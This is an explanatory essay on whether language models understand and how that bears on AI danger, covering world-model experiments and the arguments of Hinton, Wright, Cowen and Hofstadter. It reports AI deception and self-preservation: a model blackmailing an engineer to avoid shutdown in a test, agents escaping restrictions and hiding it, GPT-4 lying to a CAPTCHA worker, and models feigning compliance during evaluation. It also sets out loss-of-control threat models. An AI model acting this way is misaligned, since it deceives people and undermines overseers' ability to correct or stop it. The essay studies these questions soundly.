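# Does believing that language models understand make AI look more dangerous or less?

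## What "understanding" and "danger" mean in this dispute

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), linguistics and philosophy have argued for years over whether such a program can understand the text it handles, and many people use their answer to decide how dangerous the technology is. Some people who think models understand consider them dangerous for that reason, while others consider them safer. People who deny that models understand also disagree about whether the lack of understanding is reassuring or alarming. Much of the confusion arises because people use both "understanding" and "danger" to mean several different things.

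### How next-word prediction started an argument

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which starts out random. During training, the network receives text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A learning algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across a large part of the public internet. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or facts such as the capital of France. Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which each layer updates with information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first carry features of both animals and sport, then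 lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

Developers then train the network further on examples of instructions and good responses, and use human ratings of its outputs to make it produce more of what the raters prefer. For newer "reasoning" models, they also reward writing out intermediate steps before an answer. So "it just predicts the next word" is an incomplete description of any system now on sale.

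The argument began with prediction, though. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller separated form, the observable marks and sounds of language, from meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarizes their definition of meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. A network trained on text alone receives only form, so in their view it has nothing to learn meaning from.

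There were also practical grounds for suspicion. BERT, an early language model, reached near-human scores on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers noticed that words such as "not" indicated the right answer. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT did no better than random guessing.

Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution "optimizes" for little more than survival and reproduction, and it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This is a good answer to the view that the training objective settles whether models understand. But it doesn't show that any particular model understands anything, because a network might predict text well either by grasping what the text is about or by storing an enormous number of correlations.

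### Two camps, several questions

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described a field divided over whether these models understand language, and a survey that year found language researchers split almost exactly in half. One camp argued that models did well on tests of reading and reasoning, and did better as they grew. The other replied that models have no experience of the world and no mental model of it, and can use the word "tickle" without ever having been tickled. It attributed the first camp's enthusiasm to the Eliza effect, the human habit of seeing a mind behind humanlike words, named after a 1960s chatbot.

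The first camp is describing what models do and the second what they lack, and both could be right. Distinguishing four senses of "understanding" helps show where they actually disagree. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the philosophical and technical literature in nearly the same way.

*Functional understanding* is the ability to use information correctly across many situations, including new ones, whether or not the system experiences anything. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define this mathematically. They treat a subject as a set of questions, with a probability attached to each and a score between 0 and 1 for every answer. A system understands the subject if its average score clears a pass mark, say 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer (one that scores zero) stays below some tiny threshold. The second condition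 is harder to meet, because a 95% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a single ridiculous answer requires a rate of no more than about one in 19,000. In 2024 they judged that current models failed this test outside very narrow subjects such as capital cities. Models have since improved enormously and can now do research mathematics, but a system with an excellent average score can still fail if it gives ridiculous answers too often.

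A *world model* is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system uses to predict or plan. To show how this differs from performance, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and is right 83% of the time. The other computes it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores must prefer the table, but someone who cares about internal structure will prefer the equation, which also works for times missing from the table. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes roughly the structural view that a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction.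 Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet that standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

*Grounding* is a connection between words and the things they are about. People today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers links them to him. Some philosophers think a model trained on those speakers' writing inherits the link, while critics say grounding requires senses, a body or an intention to communicate. The philosopher Cheryl Chen, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not." *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* concedes that a text-only model never sees Paris or touches an apple, but asks whether reference requires humanlike contact with the world or whether that is only one way to achieve it. The objection about missing senses also applies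 less than it did in 2020, since many leading models now take in images and sound.

*Conscious understanding* requires subjective experience, so a system without experience cannot have it, however well it performs.

### The zombie chatbot

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) borrow the idea to find out which sense of understanding people have in mind. They ask whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Z beats humans on every language test that exists or ever will, but it only does arithmetic and seems to have no experience. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights.

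People who say Z understands mean functional understanding, and they would settle whether a model has it by writing harder and harder tests. People who say Z doesn't understand are requiring consciousness, because that is all Z lacks, and no test score could change their minds. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of every model and still disagree about whether the models understand.

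An obvious objection is that whether Z understands depends on how it works. If Z were a gigantic table of stored replies, many people would deny that it understood anything, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that a finite table must run out, since language allows endlessly many sentences, and that a misleading correlation must, by definition, fail somewhere. Since Z never fails, it cannot work in either way. This argument holds for Z, but only because they stipulated that Z is perfect. Real models do fail, and it is still an open question whether a good answer from one came from a table, a shortcut or something closer to a map of the subject.

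Z could do the same damage to a bank's computers as a conscious twin that behaved identically. Someone who argues that models do not understand because they feel nothing has therefore not yet said anything about what models can do.

### A board inside one model, a broken map inside another

Researchers can study by experiment whether models contain world models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs between two of the player's own, so legality depends on the state of the whole board. They gave the network only the move lists, written in 60 symbols, one for each playable square, with no board and no indication that the squares had neighbors.

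After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memory cannot explain this, because the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of games that began with one particular opening of the four possible, and its error rate was still 0.02%. They then trained a probe, a separate small classifier, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. At the best layer the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

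A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the decisive step for Li and colleagues was to change the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped. The network's predictions then changed to match the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board.

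The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections, and had them produce routes between new pairs of points. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The researchers distrusted that number because a program can also score well by guessing. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

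So they devised a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the wandering network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The flaws also had practical effects. With random detours at just 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes dropped from 99% to 69%. The wandering network's share was still 97% when detours replaced half its turns.

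For two years this study was the standard reply to Othello-GPT, but it now needs a correction. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering network, which had produced the broken map, and found a faithful map inside. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that position to an intersection next to the destination, the network took the turn that was correct from the new intersection in 93% of trials, and never did so without the edit. The network goes wrong when it loses track of the taxi's position. Thousands of intersections share a small internal space, and late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the true intersection weakens and a wrong one can take over. Strengthening the right signal raised the share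 of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The correction does not help every network. In the one trained on shortest routes, the same technique was that reliable for only 12.7% of intersections. Training data seems to make most of the difference. It also mattered when Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to Othello-GPT, where the version trained on random games passed and the version trained on championship games failed.

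All these networks were trained on small, orderly worlds, so we can't infer from them what a frontier model has learned about medicine. They do show that training on prediction alone can produce a world model but often doesn't, and that a network with a good world model can still make serious mistakes.

### Understanding, agency and values

Agency means pursuing goals through a series of actions. A system can have a lot of agency and little understanding, or the reverse. By Goldstein and Stanovsky's definition, a chess engine functionally understands chess better than any human, but it pursues no goals outside the game. A clumsy agent with access to someone's files can work steadily toward a goal it has badly misread. People often conflate agency and understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a scholar who compares models to libraries and concludes that intelligence, agency "and by extension,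 understanding" are the wrong categories for them. A library pursues no goals, but a lack of agency doesn't settle whether a system that can answer new questions understands them.

Good values are also separate from understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which a burglar asks where the most expensive item in the house is. GPT-4 consistently recommended pointing to the wrong room, while an older model could not do this. Deceiving a burglar takes some grasp of what other people believe and how to change it, and defrauding a pensioner takes the same grasp.

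### Four dangers

"Dangerous" also needs defining, because a person worried about false medical advice and a person worried about human extinction may both call AI dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and published in February, covers four dangers relevant to this dispute.

The plainest kind of danger is error. Models have invented legal precedents and written faulty code, and in one study they gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Models with more functional understanding make fewer such errors, almost by definition. Errors are more dangerous in agents, which act before anyone has checked their output.

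People overtrust a system when they accept its output without enough scrutiny, a tendency the safety report calls "automation bias". Misattribution, which means crediting a system with an ability it lacks or denying it one it has, contributes to this. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could score in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Such a score is decent evidence of wider legal ability in a law graduate, but it may not be in a machine, in which case trust based on it is misplaced. A more accurate system can even make overtrust worse if its users stop checking its output.

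In misuse, a person supplies the bad intention. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. A model needs functional understanding to be misused in these ways, but it doesn't need bad values or consciousness, and it may not need much agency.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. According to the safety report, it requires three things: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Understanding and much of agency belong under capabilities, values belong under propensity, and people decide the deployment. Whether a system understands is therefore only part of one condition, which is not enough to conclude that it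 will take over or that it can't. In the report's judgment, systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities, but that judgment rests on evidence published before December 2025, which is now a year old.

People who draw conclusions about danger from whether language models understand therefore need a further premise about agency, values, or how humans will use the models. Different premises lead to four different inferences.

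| | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Models understand** | A system that grasps how people and the world work can outmaneuver us, or help somebody else do it. | A system that grasps what people mean can act on the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. |
| **Models do not understand** | A fluent system with no grasp of its subject fails in ways nobody expects, and people rely on it anyway. | A system that only recombines text lacks what it would take to become a serious threat. |

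## Geoffrey Hinton's argument that models understand and are therefore dangerous

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to argue that language models are dangerous because they understand. He is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers preferred to program rules of reasoning by hand. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. In May 2023 he left Google to "blow the whistle" on the technology he had helped create, as he explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*.

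He gives the parts of his argument in different lectures and interviews. Put in order, they are:

1. Predicting text well requires understanding it. Language models predict text very well, so they understand it.
2. Identical digital copies of a model can pool what they learn far faster than people can.
3. Systems that understand, and that learn this way, will therefore become more intelligent than people.
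4. A system with a goal and the freedom to plan will derive subgoals, including its own survival and more control.
5. A less intelligent party rarely controls a more intelligent one, so people will probably lose control.

### Words that change shape to fit

When the American journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, Wright assumed, like most people in AI at the time, that a machine could use words skillfully only if a person built their meanings into it. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) admits that he was wrong. A language model develops its own way of representing what words mean during training, without being given a dictionary. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that a system with no linguistic knowledge works much better, then clarified that it has lots of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people."

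Hinton thinks this knowledge consists of features, the long lists of numbers that a network assigns to words, and of the ways those features interact. In his lectures he compares words to Lego bricks with many dimensions and flexible shapes. Each word starts with a rough shape and then adjusts to fit the words around it, as "bat" does when "baseball" has appeared earlier. In his view, the system has understood a sentence once the shapes of all its words fit together, with no later stage at which a mind adds the meaning. He believes that people understand sentences in much the same way.

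That last claim is the controversial one, and Hinton defended it in a 2023 interview with Harry Lambert of the New Statesman. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the key passages in *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work.) Hinton told Lambert that understanding is an updating of what a system knows and "isn't some kind of magic internal essence". He denies that there is an "inner theatre", the private stage most people imagine inside the head, where a picnic appears when somebody asks them to picture one. In his view, the perceptual system produces a response to the request, and nobody sits inside watching it.

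In the same interview, Lambert asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his view of the risk. Hinton named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the danger is rubbish. He said their dispute was all a question of whether ChatGPT "understands what it's saying", and that he thinks it does. He conceded that ChatGPT doesn't understand some aspects of the world it describes. But he rejected LeCun's view that understanding requires physical action in the world, because that would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes.

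The black-hole example works against a strict rule that nobody can understand what they can't touch. It is weaker against the claim that understanding has to start with touching things, since astrophysicists handled and dropped objects as children before they studied gravity. Another problem with step 1 is that good prediction is evidence of understanding but doesn't guarantee it. The network trained on Manhattan's shortest taxi routes predicted well without a reliable map of the city.

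Hinton can accept that, because he treats understanding and reasoning as matters of degree. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about an Apple paper in which reasoning models solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones. Hinton answered that a young adult who solves easy problems and gives up on very hard ones can still reason, just not very well, according to the transcript Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson then asked whether such a system would also give up on the hard problems it would have to solve to do real harm. "It depends how smart they get," Hinton said. This is a fair answer, but it makes his argument depend more on how fast models improve than on whether they understand.

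### What identical copies can share

Step 2 is the most original part of the argument. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights using a list of numbers called the gradient. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same network, give each copy different data, average their gradients and apply the result to all of them. Each copy then also learns from the data given to all the others.

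This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. Brains are analog, and no two have the same wiring. A list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to anyone else, so people have to pass on what they know in sentences.

Hinton estimates that a sentence conveys about 100 bits, while copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits by averaging their gradients. To convey even one trillion bits, a person would have to speak ten billion sentences, which would take roughly 1,600 years without a break at one sentence every five seconds.

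The ratio exaggerates the advantage, though, because it compares how much information two channels can carry, not how much is learned through them. Gradients consist largely of tiny, overlapping adjustments, and a network may need a huge number of examples to learn what a person learns from one good explanation. The pooling also happens during training, and a model doesn't ordinarily change its weights because of a conversation with a customer. Even if the advantage is much smaller than the ratio suggests, no human institution has anything like it, since a hospital, for example, can't average what its surgeons have learned.

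### Why he changed his mind in 2023

Hinton admitted at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his colleagues had long assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). When people asked why he worked on AI, he used to repeat J. Robert Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with anything "technically sweet" (Alpañés, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*). By May 2023 he was having "serious second thoughts", according to Hamilton (2023) in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*.

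Hinton had already said in 2018 that networks know things about language, so his worry did not come from suddenly discovering this. In the interview behind U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he explained that digital intelligence might have an unexpected advantage over biological intelligence. The New Yorker quoted him the same year on how much better models are than people at sharing knowledge with one another. Step 2 and a shorter timetable were the new parts of his thinking.

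So Hinton believed for years that networks acquire real knowledge of language without being alarmed. ChatGPT and its rivals no doubt made him more confident that they understand, and greater confidence in step 1 makes step 3 more likely. Still, his history suggests that deciding whether models understand doesn't settle whether they are dangerous.

### From an errand to a struggle for control

In steps 4 and 5 Hinton turns from what models know to what they do. An agent has to be able to set itself subgoals. His example is that someone traveling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and so is survival, since an agent that is switched off can't achieve anything. Hinton therefore expects agents to seek both, even if no one builds in those desires. In July 2025 he stressed that the systems would work out that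 they need to survive, rather than having an instinct for it.

His favorite evidence is a model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. This happened in a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers had built as a test, so it shows that a model can come up with the strategy, but not how often one would use it in real work. In September 2026 he added another example, in which OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions during a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He pointed out that the agents had worked out how to cooperate and had conspired to hide what they did (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

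Hinton argues that a superintelligent model would talk the person in charge of its off switch out of using it. He said this in a November 2026 interview for the American television program *Firing Line*, which appears in Chinese translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Models are already roughly as good as people at persuasion, he said, and a superintelligent one would be far better. He rejects plans to keep AI submissive for the same reason. In August 2025 he told an industry conference that such systems would find "all sorts of ways to get around that", as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

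For step 5, Hinton draws on nature. According to Field, he said at the Hinton Lectures that nature has few examples of more intelligent beings taking orders from less intelligent ones, and he compared human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This is the weakest evidence in the argument, because nature has no comparable case in which an animal designed a more intelligent animal, chose what it learned and could inspect its brain.

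Hinton also recognizes an exception. A baby gets what it needs from a much more intelligent mother because she cares about it, perhaps more than about herself. He now thinks people should try to build AI that cares about them in the same way, but he says today's training instead produces systems that are very clever and obsessed with reward. If the exception is possible, though, his conclusion depends on the more intelligent party's goals as well as its intelligence.

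Hinton accepts this. "Being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things," he said in Toronto. In September he gave an example in which more understanding helps. If someone told an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that the person wanted a better world for people to live in, and probably didn't intend to have them killed. Hinton said greater intelligence might make us safer if the system's main concern were our well-being, but at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

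The steps of the argument depend on understanding to different degrees. Step 1 is entirely about understanding. Step 2 doesn't need it, since copies of a spam filter can average their gradients too. Step 3 needs functional understanding, because rapid learning makes a system more intelligent only if it can use what it learns on new problems. Step 4 requires a system to understand its situation well enough to see that it will fail if someone switches it off, but the step depends mostly on agency. Step 5 depends on relative ability and on values. None of the steps requires a system to feel anything.

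### Why he seldom says that models are conscious

In the New Statesman interview, Hinton treated consciousness as a "pre-scientific concept" that he could do without. He had become bolder by June 2025, when he held a debate in Toronto with Nick Frosst, a former protégé who co-founded the AI company Cohere. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Hinton insisted language models can have subjective experience and are "quite close" to humans in consciousness. Frosst rated them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree." He agreed that AI safety matters but disputed the extent and nature of the risks. The two men differed on both consciousness and risk in the way one would expect from Hinton's argument, though two people are little evidence of which opinion produced the other.

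A year later, Hinton went further and said he believes models are already conscious. The interview appears in Chinese in *Hinton吹哨了* ("Hinton has blown the whistle") by 听雨 (2026). He said he seldom talks about this belief because it makes people resist the rest of what he says about safety.

His evidence was a research paper describing a chatbot that asked its testers whether they were testing it. The researchers wrote that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and Hinton argued that in ordinary speech, being aware of something means being conscious of it. This is weak evidence, because people also say that a phone "knows" where it is. His stronger argument rejects the idea of consciousness as an inner theatre, which he calls a bad theory that almost everyone believes. If people have no inner show, a machine can't be missing one, and "conscious" describes something a sufficiently complex computation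 does. His 2023 and 2026 statements are therefore more consistent than they look, because he dropped the old concept of consciousness and then applied the word in a new sense to both people and machines.

He repeated the claim to the Telegraph in October 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) notes that much of the scientific community disagrees. Who is right makes little difference to the argument about danger. Hinton's reason for keeping quiet about consciousness shows that he thinks people can accept the warning without accepting that models are conscious, and he could hardly leave the subject out if the warning depended on it.

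### The warnings of autumn 2026

On September 16, 2026, Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for US senators, and afterwards told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He later said the senators responded best to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies show that their products are safe. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and he describes regulation as a steering wheel rather than a brake. In an October 6 podcast, summarized in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politics, but that the senators who attended were the ones already concerned about AI. He said the world had one or two years to prepare.

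Those proposals concern what AI agents can do and who has to prove that they are safe, so a senator could vote for all of them while believing that models understand nothing.

Hinton used to think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was 10 or 20 years away. In the *Firing Line* interview he said it might arrive within a few years, citing conversations with people inside the big technology companies. He noted that AI already writes nearly all the code at Anthropic and speeds up its research. According to EFE's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he predicted in October that people would eventually be unable to follow some of what AI tells them, just as rats cannot understand prime numbers.

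Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, and he now says he was off by about a factor of three. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in the Guardian on October 13 that rogue agents communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

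In another Guardian interview, on November 3, he predicted that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant a disaster big enough to frighten world leaders, such as an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply that brings down the financial system for a long time. He thought the world could recover from it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, adds that Hinton denies being a "doomer".

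### How likely does he think catastrophe is?

Hinton's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called his p(doom), is usually given as 10% to 20%. The event and time period it covers vary from one interview to the next.

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades had risen, and put it at 10% to 20%, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). In April 2025 he spoke of a takeover instead, saying in a television interview covered by Fortune that there was a "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He called that figure a "wild guess" and was surer of a much wider range, "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". That July, Thompson asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the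 next 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, adding that all such numbers are "just gut feelings". He agreed that he meant a 20% chance of losing everybody.

Huang complained that the 10% to 20% estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in October 2026 that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't support the estimate Huang was criticizing.

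On October 21, El País ran an interview under a headline quoting Hinton: "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". That is a tenth of the low end of his usual range. The gap may be partly because destroying humanity is a narrower event than taking control from it, but his BBC estimate was also about extinction. A month later, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might rise up and exterminate mankind. Hinton said, "I think there is a significant chance of that," but didn't give a number.

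Hinton probably didn't calculate any of these figures from the five steps. Between late 2024 and late 2026, superintelligence came to seem much closer to him and agents began to escape their restrictions, which should both have raised his estimate. But he also said in June 2026 that he was somewhat more optimistic than a year or two before, because he could now see ways to build systems that care about people or that only make predictions and never act. Perhaps these changes cancelled out, but more likely he uses "10% to 20%" to say that the danger is serious and that nobody can measure it.

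### Wright's version: a machine that can read people

Wright's book *The God Test*, the source of his 2026 article, gives a more specific argument that understanding makes AI dangerous. He focuses on the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, which psychologists call theory of mind and he calls cognitive empathy. Hinton had touched on this in October 2023, when he predicted that AI would manipulate people because it would have learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli" (Fortune, 2024).

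Wright's main example is an experiment from early 2023. Wright credits it to Microsoft, but the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had to hire people online to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. One worker grew suspicious and asked whether it was a robot. It answered no and claimed to have a vision impairment. When the researchers prompted the model for its reasoning, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. To choose that lie, the model had to represent what the worker believed and how the worker would react to the truth.

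Nobody had deliberately built in this ability. Wright cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-3 answered 40% of classic theory-of-mind questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. These scores need caution, because the classic questions and their answers appear in many textbooks, and because a model can score well by picking up clues in the wording, as BERT once did. The CAPTCHA lie is better evidence in one respect, because the model improvised it in response to a particular person's suspicion.

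Wright then adds a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers let models discover a fake memo saying that they were still being evaluated and would not be deployed if they failed. The models also learned that their evaluators wanted behavior that conflicted with their basic instructions. Several models complied with the evaluators more often during the evaluation than after deployment. The instructions they were protecting were benign, but Wright's point is that the models could feign compliance to their overseers.

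Wright uses all this against LeCun, whom he describes as arguing that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises. That reassurance requires people to understand AI better than AI understands people. Studies have already found models more persuasive than humans, and in one of them the models also made better use of background information about the people they were trying to persuade. Social media supplies plenty of such information. A system with subtle enough cognitive empathy could come to understand us better than we understand it, which would give it the advantage.

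Wright's argument is better than Hinton's in some ways. He names the kind of understanding that matters and explains how it leads to harm. He also doesn't need AI to surpass people at everything, since a system that was mediocre at physics could still be an exceptional liar. The argument also covers misuse, because a fraudster can supply the bad intention. For loss of control, however, Wright needs the same additional premise as Hinton. Skill at reading minds can serve a con artist or a good nurse, and he reaches the threatening case by supposing that AIs will end up competing with us for influence.

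### Cowen's objection

Cowen read the New Statesman interview in 2023 and thought Hinton's reasoning was wrong. As he interpreted it, Hinton saw a significant risk because ChatGPT's understanding is no less valid than ours, and the argument depends on humans and AIs being fundamentally alike. Cowen rejects that likeness because he is sure that people have some kind of inner theatre, even if it doesn't control them and they can't see clearly how it works. He also quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who was surprised that Hinton seemed to regard the difference between AI and the human mind as a matter of scale.

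Cowen's sharper point is that AI need not resemble people to be very dangerous. Even if people have an inner theatre and machines do not, a machine could still design a virus or break into a power grid. Hinton's view, Cowen wrote, "oddly cuts against his own AGI risk argument", because it makes the danger appear to depend on a doubtful theory of the mind that anyone can reject.

Cowen was also irritated by arguments from authority. Hinton had signed a public letter about the risk, and his name influenced people who had never looked at his reasons. The complaint still has some merit. On *Firing Line*, the host asked Hinton why Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, was wrong to call the extinction threat overhyped. Hinton replied by contrasting experts who had left AI companies to warn the public with company owners who have a financial interest in avoiding regulation. That might help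 a viewer decide whom to trust, but it doesn't explain why Li is wrong about the threat.

Hinton has a good reply to the main objection. He brings up the resemblance between models and people to answer LeCun and others, who offer the reassurance that models lack something people have and will therefore remain limited. If people understand by fitting features together, and models do the same, then that particular barrier doesn't exist. Hinton can argue this without claiming that a machine must resemble us to be dangerous. The resemblance is one reason to expect powerful machines, and Cowen can expect them for other reasons. Hinton has since come to emphasize the differences. In October 2026 he called models "alien beings", and step 2 of his argument is about something no human brain can do.

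The reply means giving up some of what Hinton told Lambert in 2023. If a machine that differed from us inwardly could be just as dangerous, then his dispute with LeCun can't only be about whether ChatGPT understands what it says. It must also be about what such systems will be able to do and what they will try to do. Hinton answered along these lines when Thompson put LeCun's case to him in July 2025. He said the models were getting better at reasoning and at building world models, and were already very good at persuading people.

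## How Douglas Hofstadter and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds

Hinton treats understanding as something that makes a machine powerful. Understanding can also raise an estimate of danger by serving as a milestone. Suppose someone expects machines to understand language in about 2300, then in 2023 talks to one that seems to. That person has reason to think that later developments, including machines more intelligent than people, will also arrive sooner. This inference works even if language models are harmless in themselves, as long as the person expected understanding to come late, close to full human intelligence.

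The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both reasoned this way in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Hofstadter's trick questions

Hofstadter teaches at Indiana University and won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from matter that has no self. He always thought thinking machines were possible, since a brain is a physical object too, but he didn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

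In June 2022 The Economist published Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. It described nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, it had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose, only a vast amount of absorbed text, and that machine consciousness was at least decades away. But he asked readers not to hold him to that, because the world was changing faster than he had expected.

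Hofstadter's absurd questions were a weaker test of GPT-3 than they seemed. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argued that GPT-3 could reject such questions, with an answer such as "yo be real", if the prompt told it to. Without that instruction, it tended to answer them as if they made sense. Another forum post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, later reported that GPT-4, given some of the same questions, answered them correctly.

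### What he said he feared in 2023

Amy Jo Kim asked Hofstadter on her podcast (*Doug Hofstadter*, June 2023) which ideas from his book mattered most to people starting out in AI. He replied that it was still an open question what thinking is, and that it was misleading to call everything a chatbot produces meaningless.

Hofstadter's reason went back to a program he had written in the mid-1960s, which made sentences by taking random paths through a grammar and filling the slots with random words. Some of the results sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what they lacked. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world, consistently and over a long time. The words in his program didn't track anything, but ChatGPT's often did, even though he had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). So he felt he had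 to grant that ChatGPT's words had meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it we were.

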